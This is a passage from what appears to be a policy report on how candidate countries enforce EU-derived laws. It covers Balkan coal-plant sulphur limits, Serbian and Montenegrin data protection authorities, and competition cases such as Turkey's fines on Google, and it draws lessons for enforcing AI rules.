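But emissions did not fall once the plant had had time to make repairs. Ugljevik emitted 88,302 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2019, before the unit could have had any effect. It emitted 86,774 tonnes in 2021, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Pollution from coal plants in Western Balkans remains extreme in 2021* (2022), and 115,079 tonnes in 2025, the most since the rules began. The operator has admitted that the €85 million system does not work properly because it is an "economic burden", according to Nuttall's *Western Balkans coal plants continue to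 breach pollution limits despite legal deadlines* (2026).

The explanation makes commercial sense because a desulphurisation unit uses limestone, electricity and staff for every hour it runs and earns the plant nothing. The lender financed the construction, but the operator had to pay the running costs and faced no fine for leaving the unit off. An inspector who checked only whether Ugljevik had the unit would have passed the plant.

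Ugljevik emits 58% of the sulphur dioxide from the Bosnian plants covered by the national ceiling. Even if it had emitted none in 2025, the others would have exceeded the ceiling five times over. Most of them have no desulphurisation equipment, and the operator of the Kakanj plant did not sign a contract for a unit until 2024, at just under €63 million. One Bosnian plant, Stanari, has complied since it opened in 2016. It had to meet the limits from its first day, so its owner could not run it without a filter first and pay for one later.

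### Why the breaches lasted

The state owns most of the polluters. Elektroprivreda BiH, the public utility of the Federation, one of Bosnia's two entities, owns Tuzla 4 and Kakanj 5, two units that had opted out and had nearly used up their 20,000 hours. Balkan Green Energy News reported that the Federation's government proposed running them until 2028 and its parliament agreed. The Secretariat had already warned that this would be a clear breach of the treaty. Fining the utility would have moved money from one public account to another, and the government would have had to replace the electricity if it closed the units.

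Bankwatch's *Comply or Close* (2026) found that no national authority had fined an operator in eight years. None of the plants that used up their permitted operating hours before meeting the limits has formally closed. In Serbia, RERI sued the state utility EPS, and in 2023 the court ordered it to bring sulphur dioxide below the limits. EPS has not obeyed, and RERI has waited two years for a decision on penalties. Serbia's emissions are still five times its ceiling, although its biggest plant has a working filter.

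The Energy Community's own procedure is slow. The Secretariat sends an opening letter, then a reasoned opinion, and then asks the Ministerial Council to find a breach. The Council is made up of representatives of the members' governments, so the governments that face such cases help to decide them. If a government still does not comply, the Secretariat's last option is to ask for measures under Article 92 of the treaty, which Energy Community (2025) describes as a possible suspension of "certain rights".

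The Secretariat sent its opening letter on the Bosnian units Tuzla 4 and Kakanj 5 in October 2022 and its reasoned opinion in March 2026, according to the Energy Community's case file. Ministers meeting in Vienna at the end of November 2026 confirmed the breach, more than four years after the opening letter, and reached the same finding on Serbia's Morava plant. Both Bosnian units had been running illegally since 2022.

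The ministers' decisions change little on their own. In March 2020 they told Kosovo to correct its breaches of the directive immediately, and invited the Secretariat to start the Article 92 procedure if Kosovo had not done so by 1 July. A decision against Bosnia in December 2025 uses almost the same words, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. Neither decision mentions a fine. Between the two, at the meeting recorded in the Energy Community's *Conclusions* (2024), the ministers postponed their decisions on the requests before them.

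The EU could have used the larger rewards it controls, but candidates seem to have lost little because of their coal record. Montenegro's Pljevlja plant used up its permitted operating hours in late 2020 and kept running. Its owner has since refitted it, though Bankwatch has found no evidence that it now meets the standards. Over the same period, Montenegro became the front-runner for membership. North Macedonia still received its reform payment in December 2026, the year after Bitola set its dust record.

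A government that cannot meet a deadline can ask for an extension instead of breaking the law. Ukraine did so because Russia's attacks had destroyed much of its generating capacity. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, the ministers agreed that its plants could run during martial law, until the end of 2028 at the latest. The Balkan governments had a weaker case for an extension and little need for one, because ignoring the deadline brought no penalty.

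### Plants in countries that joined

The countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 also had old coal plants and too little money to clean them all at once. Their accession treaties granted transition periods, which gave them until a fixed date to meet a particular EU rule. Poland's treaty named the power stations that could exceed the directive's sulphur limits until the end of 2015 at the latest, and capped the country's total emissions in the meantime. Bulgaria and Romania received similar lists.

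In 2019 Ugljevik emitted 50 tonnes of sulphur dioxide per gigawatt-hour of electricity, while Poland's Bełchatów, the EU's most polluting power plant, emitted 1.1 tonnes, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Serbia's Nikola Tesla A emitted more than all of Poland's coal plants combined. In 2015 the EU's coal plants had emitted 20% more sulphur dioxide than those in the Western Balkans, but by 2020 the Balkan plants emitted two and a half times as much as the EU's.

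The design of the rules cannot explain the gap, because the Energy Community also used named plants, national totals and end dates. One difference is that once Poland was a member, the Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice for missing an end date. The Court can impose daily fines, and Polish utilities knew this when they planned their investments.

Membership also brought Poland large EU funds, and its power companies had to pay for their carbon emissions, which made old coal units less profitable. The EU also shut 30 coal plants after 2015. Polish coal contains less sulphur than Ugljevik's, so some of the difference between the two plants is not due to law. The comparison supports the view that limits with deadlines can work when backed by membership, but it cannot show how much of the reduction came from the threat of fines and how much from the money.

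### Did the carbon border levy work where the treaty failed?

Since January 2026 the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has charged importers for the carbon dioxide released in making certain goods, including electricity. The charge doesn't require the exporting government's cooperation, so a Bosnian coal plant that sells power to Croatia becomes less competitive whether or not Bosnian authorities enforce any rules.

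The effect on trade came within months. Electricity exports from Energy Community countries to the EU fell by 25% in the first quarter of 2026, despite good conditions for hydropower, according to Secretariat figures cited by Nuttall. No treaty case over the coal plants has had an effect as quickly.

Balkan Green Energy News (2024) reported that a country can escape the levy on electricity only if it joins its power market to the EU's. To do that, it must first adopt the EU's electricity laws. Serbia has told the Secretariat that it has done so, and the Secretariat has begun to check. Politika's *Србија би 2027. могла да се прикључи тржишту електричне енергије ЕУ* (2026) raised the prospect of Serbia joining the EU electricity market in 2027. Bosnia exports power too, but by the Secretariat's 2025 assessment it had put only 26% of the Energy Community's rules into effect, the lowest score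 of any member. The levy gave both countries a similar incentive, but only Serbia has done much in response, and it may also have wanted access to the market for its own sake.

The levy does not reward plants for cutting sulphur, because it puts a price on carbon dioxide. A desulphurisation unit uses electricity, so it slightly raises the plant's carbon emissions for each unit of power sold. The levy also shortens the time in which a coal plant can earn back the cost of a filter. The Secretariat suggested in 2024 that such investments no longer made financial sense, and Bankwatch now argues that it is too late to start new ones and that governments should plan closures instead.

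The levy could still reduce sulphur emissions by making plants run less. Coal generation has fallen in Bosnia, North Macedonia and Serbia, but it was falling before 2026 because generating units average 49 years old and often break down, and mines cannot supply enough coal. Governments do not have to report 2026 emissions until the end of March 2027, so nobody can yet separate the levy's effect from these other causes. The levy has not led any government to formally close a plant.

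### Breaches that everyone could see

Breaches at the coal plants are very easy to detect because the limits are numerical, governments report the emissions themselves, and Bankwatch publishes the gap between the two every June. Detection was nearly certain and governments still did not enforce the limits, so the expected loss from breaking the rule must have been smaller than the cost of complying. Better monitoring would not have changed that.

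Something similar to the Ugljevik filter case could happen under AI rules, which are harder to monitor. A company could set up a risk assessment or human-oversight procedure for an inspection and then ignore it because it slows the work down.

In other respects, AI rules look easier to enforce. An AI authority costs far less than a set of desulphurisation units, and most providers of general-purpose models are foreign companies, so a government that fined them would not be fining itself. The coal record is most relevant to AI systems that the state buys and runs, for example in policing or welfare, where the government would again be both operator and supervisor.

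## Did copying the GDPR produce working data protection authorities?

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is the closest precedent for the AI Act among the laws that candidate countries have already copied. It covers both companies and public bodies, including foreign firms that sell to people in the EU or track them. National authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Implementing it costs a government far less than cleaning up coal plants, because it mainly requires an office and trained staff.

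Most candidate countries now have a data protection law modelled on the GDPR. Serbia has applied its version since 2019, and its authority inspects more than a thousand organisations a year and usually secures compliance in small cases. But it cannot impose fines big enough to matter to a large company, and it has had little effect on online platforms and the police, which hold some of the most sensitive data.

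### Five copies and an unfinished bill

| Country | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Passed in November 2018 | August 2019 |
| Albania | Passed in December 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Passed in early 2025 | October 2025 |
| Moldova | Passed in July 2024 | August 2026 |
| Montenegro | Passed in September 2026 | 19 March 2027 |
| Ukraine | Bill, first reading in November 2024 | No date |

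In CorD Magazine's *Accessing Digital Markets*, Danilo Krivokapić, who directs the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation, called Serbia's 2018 data protection law almost a word-for-word transcription of the GDPR. He saw advantages in this, since firms could rely on EU practice to interpret unfamiliar rules. But he said parliament had also copied provisions that nobody can currently apply in Serbia and had left out the large fines. In its *Serbia Report 2025* (2025), the European Commission found the law mostly in line with the GDPR but weak on penalties, and hard to apply because it mixes the GDPR with the EU's separate directive on police data. It also found Serbia well behind in bringing its other laws into line.

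Montenegro's new data law follows the GDPR clause for clause in places, according to Rijo (2026), in *Firms face up to 4% turnover fines under Montenegro's new data law*. It replaces a 2008 act and raises the maximum fine from €20,000 to €2 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Some rules on sending data abroad, including those on the EU's standard contract clauses, take effect only when Montenegro joins the EU. Montenegro hopes to finish its accession talks by the end of 2026, almost three months before anyone can enforce the new law. On that timetable, the member states will have to judge the law on its text and on the authority's record under the old act. Portal Analitika's *EK* (2026), a Montenegrin news report from August, summarised the Commission's general view as being that the country has good laws but still struggles to apply them.

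Such a law seems easy for a government to pass. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost Growth Plan money because it carried out none of its required reforms, yet data protection was one of the few areas where the Commission saw any progress in 2025, according to BTA's *Brussels Presents Assessment Reports on EU Enlargement Countries*.

Ukraine is the exception. It still applies a law from 2010, and parliament has not finished the bill that would replace it. Parliament's human rights commissioner supervises the current law alongside many other duties. Ukraine has more to gain from the EU than most candidates, so a weak reward is unlikely to explain the delay. Its government is at war and wants wide access to data, so it probably sees more drawbacks to the new law than other candidates do.

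### What the Serbian authority does in a year

The authority, the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection, enforces two laws, one on data protection and one on public access to official documents. The figures below come from its *Report on the Activities of the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance* (2026), which covers 2025.

| Serbia's authority in 2025 | |
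|---|---|
| Permanent staff, for both laws | 132 |
| Budget, for both laws | RSD 453.6 million (about €3.9 million) |
| New cases on access to information | 17,492 |
| New cases on data protection | 5,310 |
| Data protection inspections completed | 1,169 |
| Warnings after inspections | 101 |
| Orders to restrict or stop processing | 1 |
| Data protection cases sent to court | 3 |
| Largest fine by a court on an organisation | RSD 100,000 (about €850) |

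Serbia's data protection authority passed 129 employees during 2025, the target Serbia had set for the accession talks. But the finance ministry refused the Commissioner's staffing plan for that year, which asked for 157 people in all.

Access to information, rather than data protection, made up 70% of the office's new cases in 2025, largely because of what the Commissioner calls systemic abuse. Parliament had deleted the article that dealt with abusive requests, and the Administrative Court had changed its position on who pays the lawyers' costs of a complaint. In May 2026 the authority received 1,708 cases, of which 343 concerned data protection, according to its *Overview of Activities of the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance* (2026). Comparing the office's staff numbers with the target therefore doesn't show how little of its work is data protection.

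The authority does function in practice and gets results in individual cases. In 2025 it ordered organisations to comply with 73 people's requests, mostly to see or delete their data, and 68 had obeyed by the time it reported. Of the 102 organisations it warned or restricted after an inspection, 93 did what it asked. Courts have reviewed 195 of its data protection decisions since it began this work and upheld 185.

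The authority's choice of inspection targets is less convincing. Of the 1,087 planned inspections it started in 2025, 330 were in the justice sector, 234 at scientific and cultural institutions, 135 of apartment-building managers and 57 of sports organisations. Only 2 were of national authorities, although 88 of the year's 198 complaints from the public concerned the Interior Ministry.

Part of the reason may be how the authority plans inspections. It sends out questionnaires, estimates each organisation's risk from the answers and uses those estimates to plan the next year's inspections. Of the 1,506 organisations it assessed this way in 2025, it put four in the high or critical categories, and 460 others never returned the form. The AI Act also lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so an AI authority that relied on their answers could inspect the wrong firms.

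### Fines that cost less than the authority's own legal bills

The Serbian authority can issue a small fixed penalty for certain offences. For anything more serious, it has to file a case with a misdemeanour court, which can fine a company up to about €16,000, by Krivokapić's estimate. A firm that saves €50,000 by ignoring the law has no financial reason to comply, even if it is certain to be caught.

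Actual fines are much smaller. In 2025 the courts told the authority of eight first-instance decisions in personal data cases it had brought. They dropped four of the cases, three of them because the time limit had expired, and issued one warning. In the other three, they fined organisations and their managers a total of RSD 275,000, or about €2,300. In the same year the authority paid RSD 6.1 million under court decisions against it, mostly because of the abusive information requests. That is about 22 times the total of the fines.

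Serbia's data protection authority has gone to court less often since the country copied the GDPR, even though the reform was supposed to strengthen enforcement. It filed 216 cases under the old law from 2010 until the new one took effect in August 2019, or about 22 a year. It has filed 34 under the new law, or about five a year. Some decline was inevitable, because many of the old cases concerned failures to keep or register records of databases, and the GDPR model dropped the duty to register them.

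Few Serbian organisations seem worried about enforcement. More than 12,000 public bodies must appoint a data protection officer and send the authority that person's contact details, but 4,476 had done so by the end of 2025. The Commissioner considers this the least demanding duty in the law. Organisations must also report serious data breaches, and the authority received 254 reports in more than six years. Ireland has a smaller population but receives over 7,000 a year. Many international firms report there because their European headquarters are in Dublin, but that cannot account for a gap this wide. The Commissioner suspects that Serbian organisations leave breaches unreported to avoid an inspection or damage to their reputation.

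Serbia has the same trouble with other reforms. The Intersectoral Working Group for the Reform Agenda Monitoring, an independent body, judged in its *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) that the government had achieved 6 of the 34 steps due by the end of 2025. Almost all six involved numerical targets or technical changes to legislation.

### How well do member states do?

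A fair comparison for Serbia is with actual EU members, which also fall short of the ideal. Ireland's data protection authority, which had a budget of about €28 million in 2024, issued the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023. But Ireland supervises most of the big American platforms for the whole EU, and few other members have an authority with such resources.

Croatia is a better comparison, since it borders Serbia, shares much of its legal history and joined the EU only in 2013. Its authority fined a debt collector, EOS Matrix, €5.47 million in 2023, more than 300 times the maximum fine in Serbia. The difference comes mostly from Serbia's cap, which its parliament could raise quickly. Serbia's reliance on courts is not the main obstacle, because Denmark also leaves GDPR fines to its courts, as the regulation allows.

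EU members are slow to enforce the GDPR. The privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect in May 2018, and the Irish authority did not announce its decisions until January 2023. It imposed fines of €390 million only after other national authorities overruled it. Firms usually appeal, so Ireland has collected only a small part of the fines it has imposed. The EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases in 2025, but they do not apply until 2027.

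So a candidate country that takes years to decide a difficult case is behaving much like a member state. Serbia differs in how little a company has to pay if it loses.

### Platforms without an office in Belgrade

Serbia's data protection law, like the GDPR, requires many foreign companies that serve or track people in the country to name a local representative whom the authority and the public can contact. Google appointed a Belgrade law firm as its representative in 2020, after the SHARE Foundation pressed 20 large technology companies to comply.

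Another 22 foreign companies submitted appointments in 2025. Eighteen develop or make medicines, and the others sell products such as shoes, air conditioners and paper goods. None is a large online platform. Drug companies need permission from Serbian regulators to run clinical trials, which probably explains why they take the paperwork seriously, whereas a social network needs no permission to reach Serbian users.

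The authority has not punished firms for failing to appoint a representative. It has issued seven fixed penalties under the present law, five over missing records of data processing and two over data protection officers. It has not taken anyone to court under that law for failing to appoint a representative either. Even the maximum fine, about €16,000, would cost a platform less than hiring a local law firm for a year.

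In 2025 Albania's government took the cruder approach of having internet providers block TikTok for a year after one schoolboy killed another. A block does not require the company's cooperation, but it punishes users along with the firm, and a government can use it for political reasons. The Albanian government also bypassed the data protection authority.

Montenegro's new law will give it a stronger threat from March 2027. As Rijo points out, a platform that has no office in Podgorica but builds profiles of Montenegrin users falls under the wording of the law, and a fine of 4% of a large platform's turnover would be billions of euros. The fine could be hard to collect, because the company may own nothing in Montenegro and foreign courts rarely enforce another state's administrative fines.

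This power may also be short-lived. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Once Montenegro joins, its authority will pass most complaints about Meta or TikTok to the Irish authority and comment on that authority's draft decisions. If Montenegro joins in 2028 as planned, its authority will have had about a year to act against a platform on its own.

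### The cameras in Belgrade

In 2019 the Serbian police announced that they would install about 1,000 facial recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei in Belgrade. Under the new data protection law, the Interior Ministry first had to assess the risks to people's rights. That November the Commissioner found that the ministry's assessment did not meet the legal requirements, and later reached the same conclusion about a revised version.

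The ministry put up cameras anyway, officially without facial recognition. In 2021 the government then published a draft police law that would have allowed biometric surveillance of public places. It withdrew the draft after civil society protests, and did the same with a second draft in 2022. The European Commission reported in 2025 that Serbia still had no legal basis for the system and that its necessity and proportionality needed to be assessed.

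The authority's opinions therefore mattered. They gave campaigners an official finding to cite, and Serbia has not legalised the system. But an opinion alone does not get cameras removed, and outsiders cannot easily check which software the police run on the footage. An AI law would raise the same difficulty. The AI Act bans real-time facial recognition by police in public places except for listed purposes, and only where national law permits it. Joining the EU would not settle the matter, since Hungary, a member state, passed a law in 2025 that lets police use facial recognition on people who attend banned marches.

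The record is worse where state bodies are suspected of acting in secret. Since the mass protests that began in late 2024, activists and journalists have complained of spyware on their phones, in some cases after the police had held or questioned them. The Commissioner and the ombudsperson said they had opened cases, but the European Commission noted in its 2025 report that neither had reported an outcome. Nobody had been punished for leaking protesters' personal data to tabloids either. The Commissioner's office has referred suspected crimes to prosecutors 49 times since 2010. Those referrals have led to two indictments and one conviction, with a sentence of six months' probation.

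Some EU countries do no better here, because the GDPR lets each member decide whether its authority may fine public bodies. But citizens of member states have recourse beyond their national institutions, because national judges can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice and the Commission can sue the state. Serbian citizens have no such recourse through the EU.

### Adequacy decisions, a reward nobody has won

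The EU offers one trade incentive that depends on how a country protects data in practice. The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the EU. If the Commission finds that another country protects data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, it can adopt an adequacy decision, which lets European firms send data there as freely as to another member state. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have such decisions. No candidate country had one at the start of 2026.

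Without an adequacy decision, a Serbian software company or call centre with German clients usually signs the EU's standard contract clauses, and the German client must assess whether Serbian law undermines them. This takes time and adds legal fees for both sides, and some clients may prefer a supplier in Croatia.

Before granting an adequacy decision, the Commission has to consider the text of the law, whether an independent authority enforces it, and how far the police and intelligence services can access the data. A copied statute with a €16,000 cap on fines and unresolved spyware cases would be a weak application. An adequacy decision is also politically easier to obtain than membership, because member states vote on it by qualified majority and no single government can veto it. In the external incentives model, this makes the promise of adequacy more credible than the promise of accession.

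The reward is small, though. Companies find standard clauses a nuisance but have learned to work with them, and a country gains free movement of data when it joins the EU anyway. For Montenegro, two years of easier transfers are hardly worth a separate campaign. The offer makes more sense for Serbia, North Macedonia and Kosovo, where accession is years away and firms already sell services to the EU.

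### Serbia's draft law and its AI chapter

Serbia's justice ministry published a replacement for the 2018 law on 30 July 2026. The draft has 175 articles where the present law has 102, and it would separate police data from ordinary data processing, as critics had asked. According to Mijatovic, in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*, it also contains rules on AI and video surveillance that have no equivalent in the 2018 law:

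- Anyone who processes personal data with a high-risk AI system would need an impact assessment and an opinion from the Commissioner.
- Synthetic audio and video would have to carry a label.
- Developers could rely on their own "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data only in exceptional cases.
- Employers could not, as a general rule, monitor their staff by camera, and operators could keep footage for no more than six months.

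Parts of this resemble the AI Act's risk levels and labelling duties. Requiring an opinion on high-risk systems goes further than EU law. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to consult the authority only if serious risks remain after it has taken precautions, and the AI Act does not generally require a data protection authority's opinion before a high-risk system goes into use. The Serbian authority issued seven such prior opinions in 2025. If every employer with a CV-sorting tool and every bank with a credit model had to ask for one, they would face long waits or get perfunctory opinions.

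The draft's future is uncertain because the next government may start again. The public consultation closed on 10 September, and Serbia held an election in October. By November, Tuhina's *Godišnji izveštaj o napretku Srbije donosi loše ocene iz Brisela* was describing the Commission's poor marks as a verdict on the "former government".

Governments in the region are considering giving their data protection authorities a role under their AI laws, with good reason. The Serbian office knows how to run inspections, handle complaints and defend its decisions in court. Its leaders also have contacts in the EU. In February 2026, the Commissioner attended a meeting of the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate. The main subject was how to protect personal data as AI processes more of it.

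The office has few resources for data protection. If staff time were divided in proportion to the number of cases, only about 30 of its 132 employees would work on it. Salaries in 2025 averaged roughly €1,700 a month before tax, well below what an experienced engineer can earn at a Belgrade software company. The office spent about €23,000 on computer equipment that year, and its staff learned about AI in a course that Germany's development agency supported. With this training and equipment, the staff could check whether an employer has told applicants that software ranks them, or whether a bank has kept the documents the law requires, but they could not test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities. They would also struggle to judge the quality of the developer's own tests.

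## Did competition and state aid law adopted for membership get used?

Competition law is among the oldest parts of the acquis that candidates have copied, and several candidates have had authorities to apply it for about twenty years. These authorities fine ordinary companies but have had much less success in stopping their own governments from handing out subsidies. Turkey is the only candidate with a series of cases against Google and Meta.

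### Rules for companies and rules for governments

One half of EU competition policy applies to companies. It bans agreements that restrict competition, such as price-fixing cartels, and abuses of a dominant market position, such as making customers take a second product to get the first. Authorities can also block mergers or attach conditions to them. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

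The other half, state aid law, applies to governments. A grant, tax break or gift of land that favours particular companies and distorts trade is illegal unless it serves an accepted purpose, such as developing a poor region. A government must submit its plan and wait for approval before granting the aid.

Candidates accepted EU competition and state aid rules long before they could join. The Western Balkan countries did so in their stabilisation and association agreements, Ukraine and Moldova in their association agreements, and Turkey in its 1995 customs union with the EU. These rules already bind the candidates by treaty, as the Energy Community's coal rules do. Chapter 8 of the accession talks covers competition.

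### How the EU model spread

More than 130 jurisdictions now have a competition law, and most of these laws look more like the EU's than like America's. In *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019) coded dozens of provisions in the laws of 126 countries from 1957, when the EU got its own competition rules, to 2010, and compared each country's law with the EU and US models over time. The EU model became the more widely copied one in the 1990s, and its lead kept growing, although the first American statute is almost 70 years older than the EU's rules.

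They explain this in two ways. The EU pushed its model by making market access or closer political ties depend on a competition law, while the United States relied mainly on persuasion. Governments also had their own reasons to choose the EU model. It allows for goals other than low prices, including protecting small firms, and reflects more trust in officials to correct markets. It is also more precise and detailed, so countries without technical expertise can copy it more easily.

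That last advantage is a concern for anyone who expects the AI Act to work the same way, because a country that picks a law it can copy without experts may not have the experts to apply it. The dataset cannot settle this because it records only what statutes contain, so a country with a model law and no staff to enforce it scores the same as one with an active authority.

The paper's examples show how much the outcome depends on the authority applying the law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The US Federal Trade Commission had looked at the same kind of conduct and concluded that it benefited consumers. The two laws differ, but both ban the abuse of market power in some form. Until 2024, no American court had found that Google illegally kept a monopoly in search.

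### Cases against companies

Serbia gave its competition authority much stronger powers than its data protection office. Since 2009, the competition authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its turnover without going to court. Before then, it had to go through the misdemeanour courts, as the data protection office still does.

Serbia's competition authority imposed more than €3 million in fines in 2023 and about €0.5 million in 2024, according to the Commission's *Serbia Report 2025*. Even the lower figure is more than 200 times what Serbian courts imposed in the data protection cases reported to the data protection office in 2025. With so few cases, one large decision can change the annual total a lot, so the drop alone is weak evidence that enforcement declined. The Commission nevertheless asked Serbia to sustain a "credible enforcement record" and to publish its decisions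 systematically. It described the authority as relatively well equipped and as having a reputation for independence, but said the courts that hear appeals need to improve their capacity for complex competition cases "significantly".

In Albania most of the work is routine. The Albanian Competition Authority's *Press Releases* page counted 36 decisions in 2026 by about August:

| Type of decision | Number |
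|---|---|
| Mergers | 17 |
| Prohibited agreements | 12 |
| Abuse of dominance | 3 |
| Exemption for an agreement | 1 |
| Other | 3 |

Merging companies have to notify the authority, so its 17 merger decisions were responses to notifications. The 15 decisions on agreements and dominance are better evidence of its initiative, though a decision can open or close a case as well as impose a penalty. For a country of under three million people, this is enough activity to show that the authority functions.

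Albania also has to keep its adopted law current. In July 2026 its competition authority planned to consult on a new guideline for defining markets. An authority has to define the market before it can call a firm dominant. The new guideline would replace one from 2008, before most of today's platforms mattered. The EU had updated its own guidance in early 2024, partly to deal with digital services that are free to users. Albania therefore had to catch up with a text that the EU can change again.

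Ukraine imposed the largest fine in any candidate country but collected little of it. In January 2016 its Antimonopoly Committee fined Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, about 86 billion hryvnias, then roughly €3 billion, for abusing its position in gas transit. Ukrainian courts rejected Gazprom's appeals and added a penalty of the same size for late payment. But Gazprom owned little in Ukraine, and bailiffs who seized its local assets recovered only a tiny part of what it owed. In December 2019 Ukraine dropped the claim as part of a new gas transit deal.

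Ukraine's government was at odds with Russia and had no reason to protect Gazprom, and the Antimonopoly Committee won in court, but it still could not collect the fine. Montenegro's new data protection fines carry the same risk. A candidate country that fined an American or Chinese AI developer would face it too, unless the developer earned enough in the country to want to stay. A Ukrainian law that took effect in 2024 strengthened the Committee's powers to inspect companies, but better inspections do not help it collect from companies whose assets are abroad.

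In North Macedonia, as in Ukraine, a single authority is responsible for both competition and state aid law. Much of what it would have to examine comes from its own government, which offers investors in the country's industrial zones an exemption from profit tax for up to ten years.

### Ruling against one's own government

Inside the EU, the European Commission rather than national officials decides state aid cases. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion in tax advantages from Apple. Ireland did not want the money and fought the order in court, but lost in 2024.

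In a candidate country, a national authority has to enforce state aid law. Its members may owe their appointments to the politicians who promised the subsidy, and investors can often contact a minister directly. In the external incentives model, the costs of enforcement then include conflict between the authority and the people who fund it.

Albania has not finished setting up the operationally independent state aid authority required by its association agreement, which has been in force since 2009. In June 2026, perhaps three years before accession, the economy ministry was due to lead a discussion on whether to establish one, according to the Albanian Competition Authority's *Calendar of Discussion and Consultation Roundtables* (2026).

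Serbia has a separate state aid authority, but the Commission wrote in 2025 that its independence still "needs to be demonstrated" by a transparent record of decisions. Public bodies sometimes gave aid, particularly to foreign investors, without the authority's prior approval. The Commission also found a systematic lack of awareness of the rules among the bodies that grant aid, including municipalities. Tax breaks in three Serbian laws, including the law on free zones, did not comply with EU rules. Serbia had listed its aid schemes but had no timetable for correcting the incompatible ones.

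Politika's *Влада Србије усвојила кључне документе у области државне помоћи* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government adopted several key documents on state aid, including a list updated to cover all of the authority's decisions. That November, according to Poznatov's *Evropska komisija* (2026), the Commission found somewhat better progress on competition than in most of Serbia's other economic chapters, but found that state companies still have a disproportionate influence on the economy. The updated list makes breaches easier to find, but it does not make anyone notify a subsidy to a foreign investor before the factory opens.

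The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Serbia* (2026) makes the broader complaint that a persistent gap between Serbia's laws and their application is holding the country back. Members passed the resolution in July by 468 votes to 116.

Montenegro is a clear case of a candidate country applying state aid law to itself, and it shows that a state aid authority can matter. In 2019 its parliament approved about €155 million over six years to rescue the state airline, Montenegro Airlines. The country's competition agency, which also controls state aid, investigated and ruled against the support. The government closed the airline in December 2020.

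The circumstances were unusual, though, because a new government had taken office that same month, after three decades of rule by one party. The subsidy was its predecessor's promise, which made it easier for the new government to obey the agency. Within months it also set up a new state airline and gave it €30 million in capital, so the state still owned an airline that needed public money even though the agency had stopped one subsidy. By July 2026 Montenegro had nearly closed Chapter 8, according to Portal Analitika's *Crna Gora pred zatvaranjem Poglavlja 8* (2026).

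Ukraine suspended most state aid control in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. The EU also relaxed its own rules that month, but member states still had to notify the Commission of their aid plans. Ukraine's decision was understandable and probably right in the first months, but it meant the country's authority lost practice in the politically hardest part of its job.

### Turkey against Google and Meta

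Turkey passed its competition law in 1994, shortly before its customs union with the EU took effect, and modelled the law closely on the EU's. Since 2018 its Competition Authority has fined Google repeatedly and Meta at least twice. The table lists the main early decisions and one of the largest, with euro values at the exchange rates of the time.

| Date | Company | Conduct | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
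| September 2018 | Google | Contracts that favoured its search engine on Android phones | 93 million lira (€13 million) |
| February 2020 | Google | Favouring its own shopping service | 98 million lira (€15 million) |
| November 2020 | Google | Placing text adverts above ordinary search results | 197 million lira (€22 million) |
| April 2021 | Google | Favouring its own local and hotel search | 296 million lira (€31 million) |
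| October 2022 | Meta | Combining data from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | 347 million lira (€19 million) |
| December 2024 | Google | Favouring its own services in online advertising technology | 2.6 billion lira (€71 million) |

These sums are small for Google, which the Commission fined €4.34 billion in its own Android case in July 2018. Turkey's Android case matters because the authority later checked whether Google had changed its practices. In late 2019 it decided that Google's new contracts did not go far enough and imposed a further fine of 0.05% of turnover for each day of delay. That December, Google told phone makers that it could not license its apps for new models sold in Turkey. A few weeks later Google offered further changes, which the authority accepted, ending the daily fine.

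So Turkey passes even the behaviour test here, since a global firm changed its contracts as a result. The Commission's decision alone would not have produced that change, because the changes Google made to satisfy the Commission covered phones sold in the European Economic Area.

Several things made this possible. The complaint came from Yandex, a Russian rival that wanted its own search engine on Turkish phones and so had a strong incentive to help build the case. Much of the evidence was accessible because the contracts at issue bound companies that sold phones in Turkey. The Commission had also spent three years on a similar case and announced its decision two months earlier, so Turkish officials could follow a theory of harm that it had already worked out and defended.

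Turkey also has about 85 million people, so Google would have lost revenue, as well as hurting Turkish phone buyers, if it had carried out its threat to leave. The authority could wait. Montenegro, with little more than 600,000 people, would have been in a much weaker position. The daily fine also helped, because Google owed more the longer it argued.

The hope of joining the EU can hardly explain any of this. Turkey's membership prospects had been fading for more than a decade before the first Google fine. Its government had its own disputes with American platforms, and in 2020 it passed a law that lets courts severely slow access to a social network if the company refuses to appoint a local representative. These facts fit the domestic demand explanation better than the external incentives model. Given those disputes, a critic of the government could reasonably ask whether the authority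 would be as firm with a company the president liked.

Turkey's customs union with the EU also covers subsidies. Its parliament passed a state aid law in 2010, but governments kept postponing the rules needed to apply it. Turkey made Google rewrite its contracts, but never allowed similar scrutiny of its own subsidies.

Turkish users have also lost a service because of firm enforcement. During an investigation in 2024, the authority ordered Meta to stop combining data from Instagram and Threads, its newer text-based network, and Meta withdrew Threads from Turkey that April. A candidate country that made demands of an AI developer would face the same risk of losing a service, and in most candidate countries the developer would lose far less by leaving than Meta did in Turkey.

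No other candidate appears to have taken a comparable decision against Google, Meta or Apple, although all of them have some version of the same law. Since the laws are so similar, the difference in enforcement comes from market size and what governments want.

### Why this is the closest parallel to general-purpose AI

Bradford wrote in an earlier work, *Antitrust law in global markets*, that companies operate across the world while "antitrust laws regulating those activities remain national". General-purpose AI models present the same basic difficulty. A few firms, mostly in the United States and China, make the most capable ones, and the evidence of how they trained and tested them is in their own offices.

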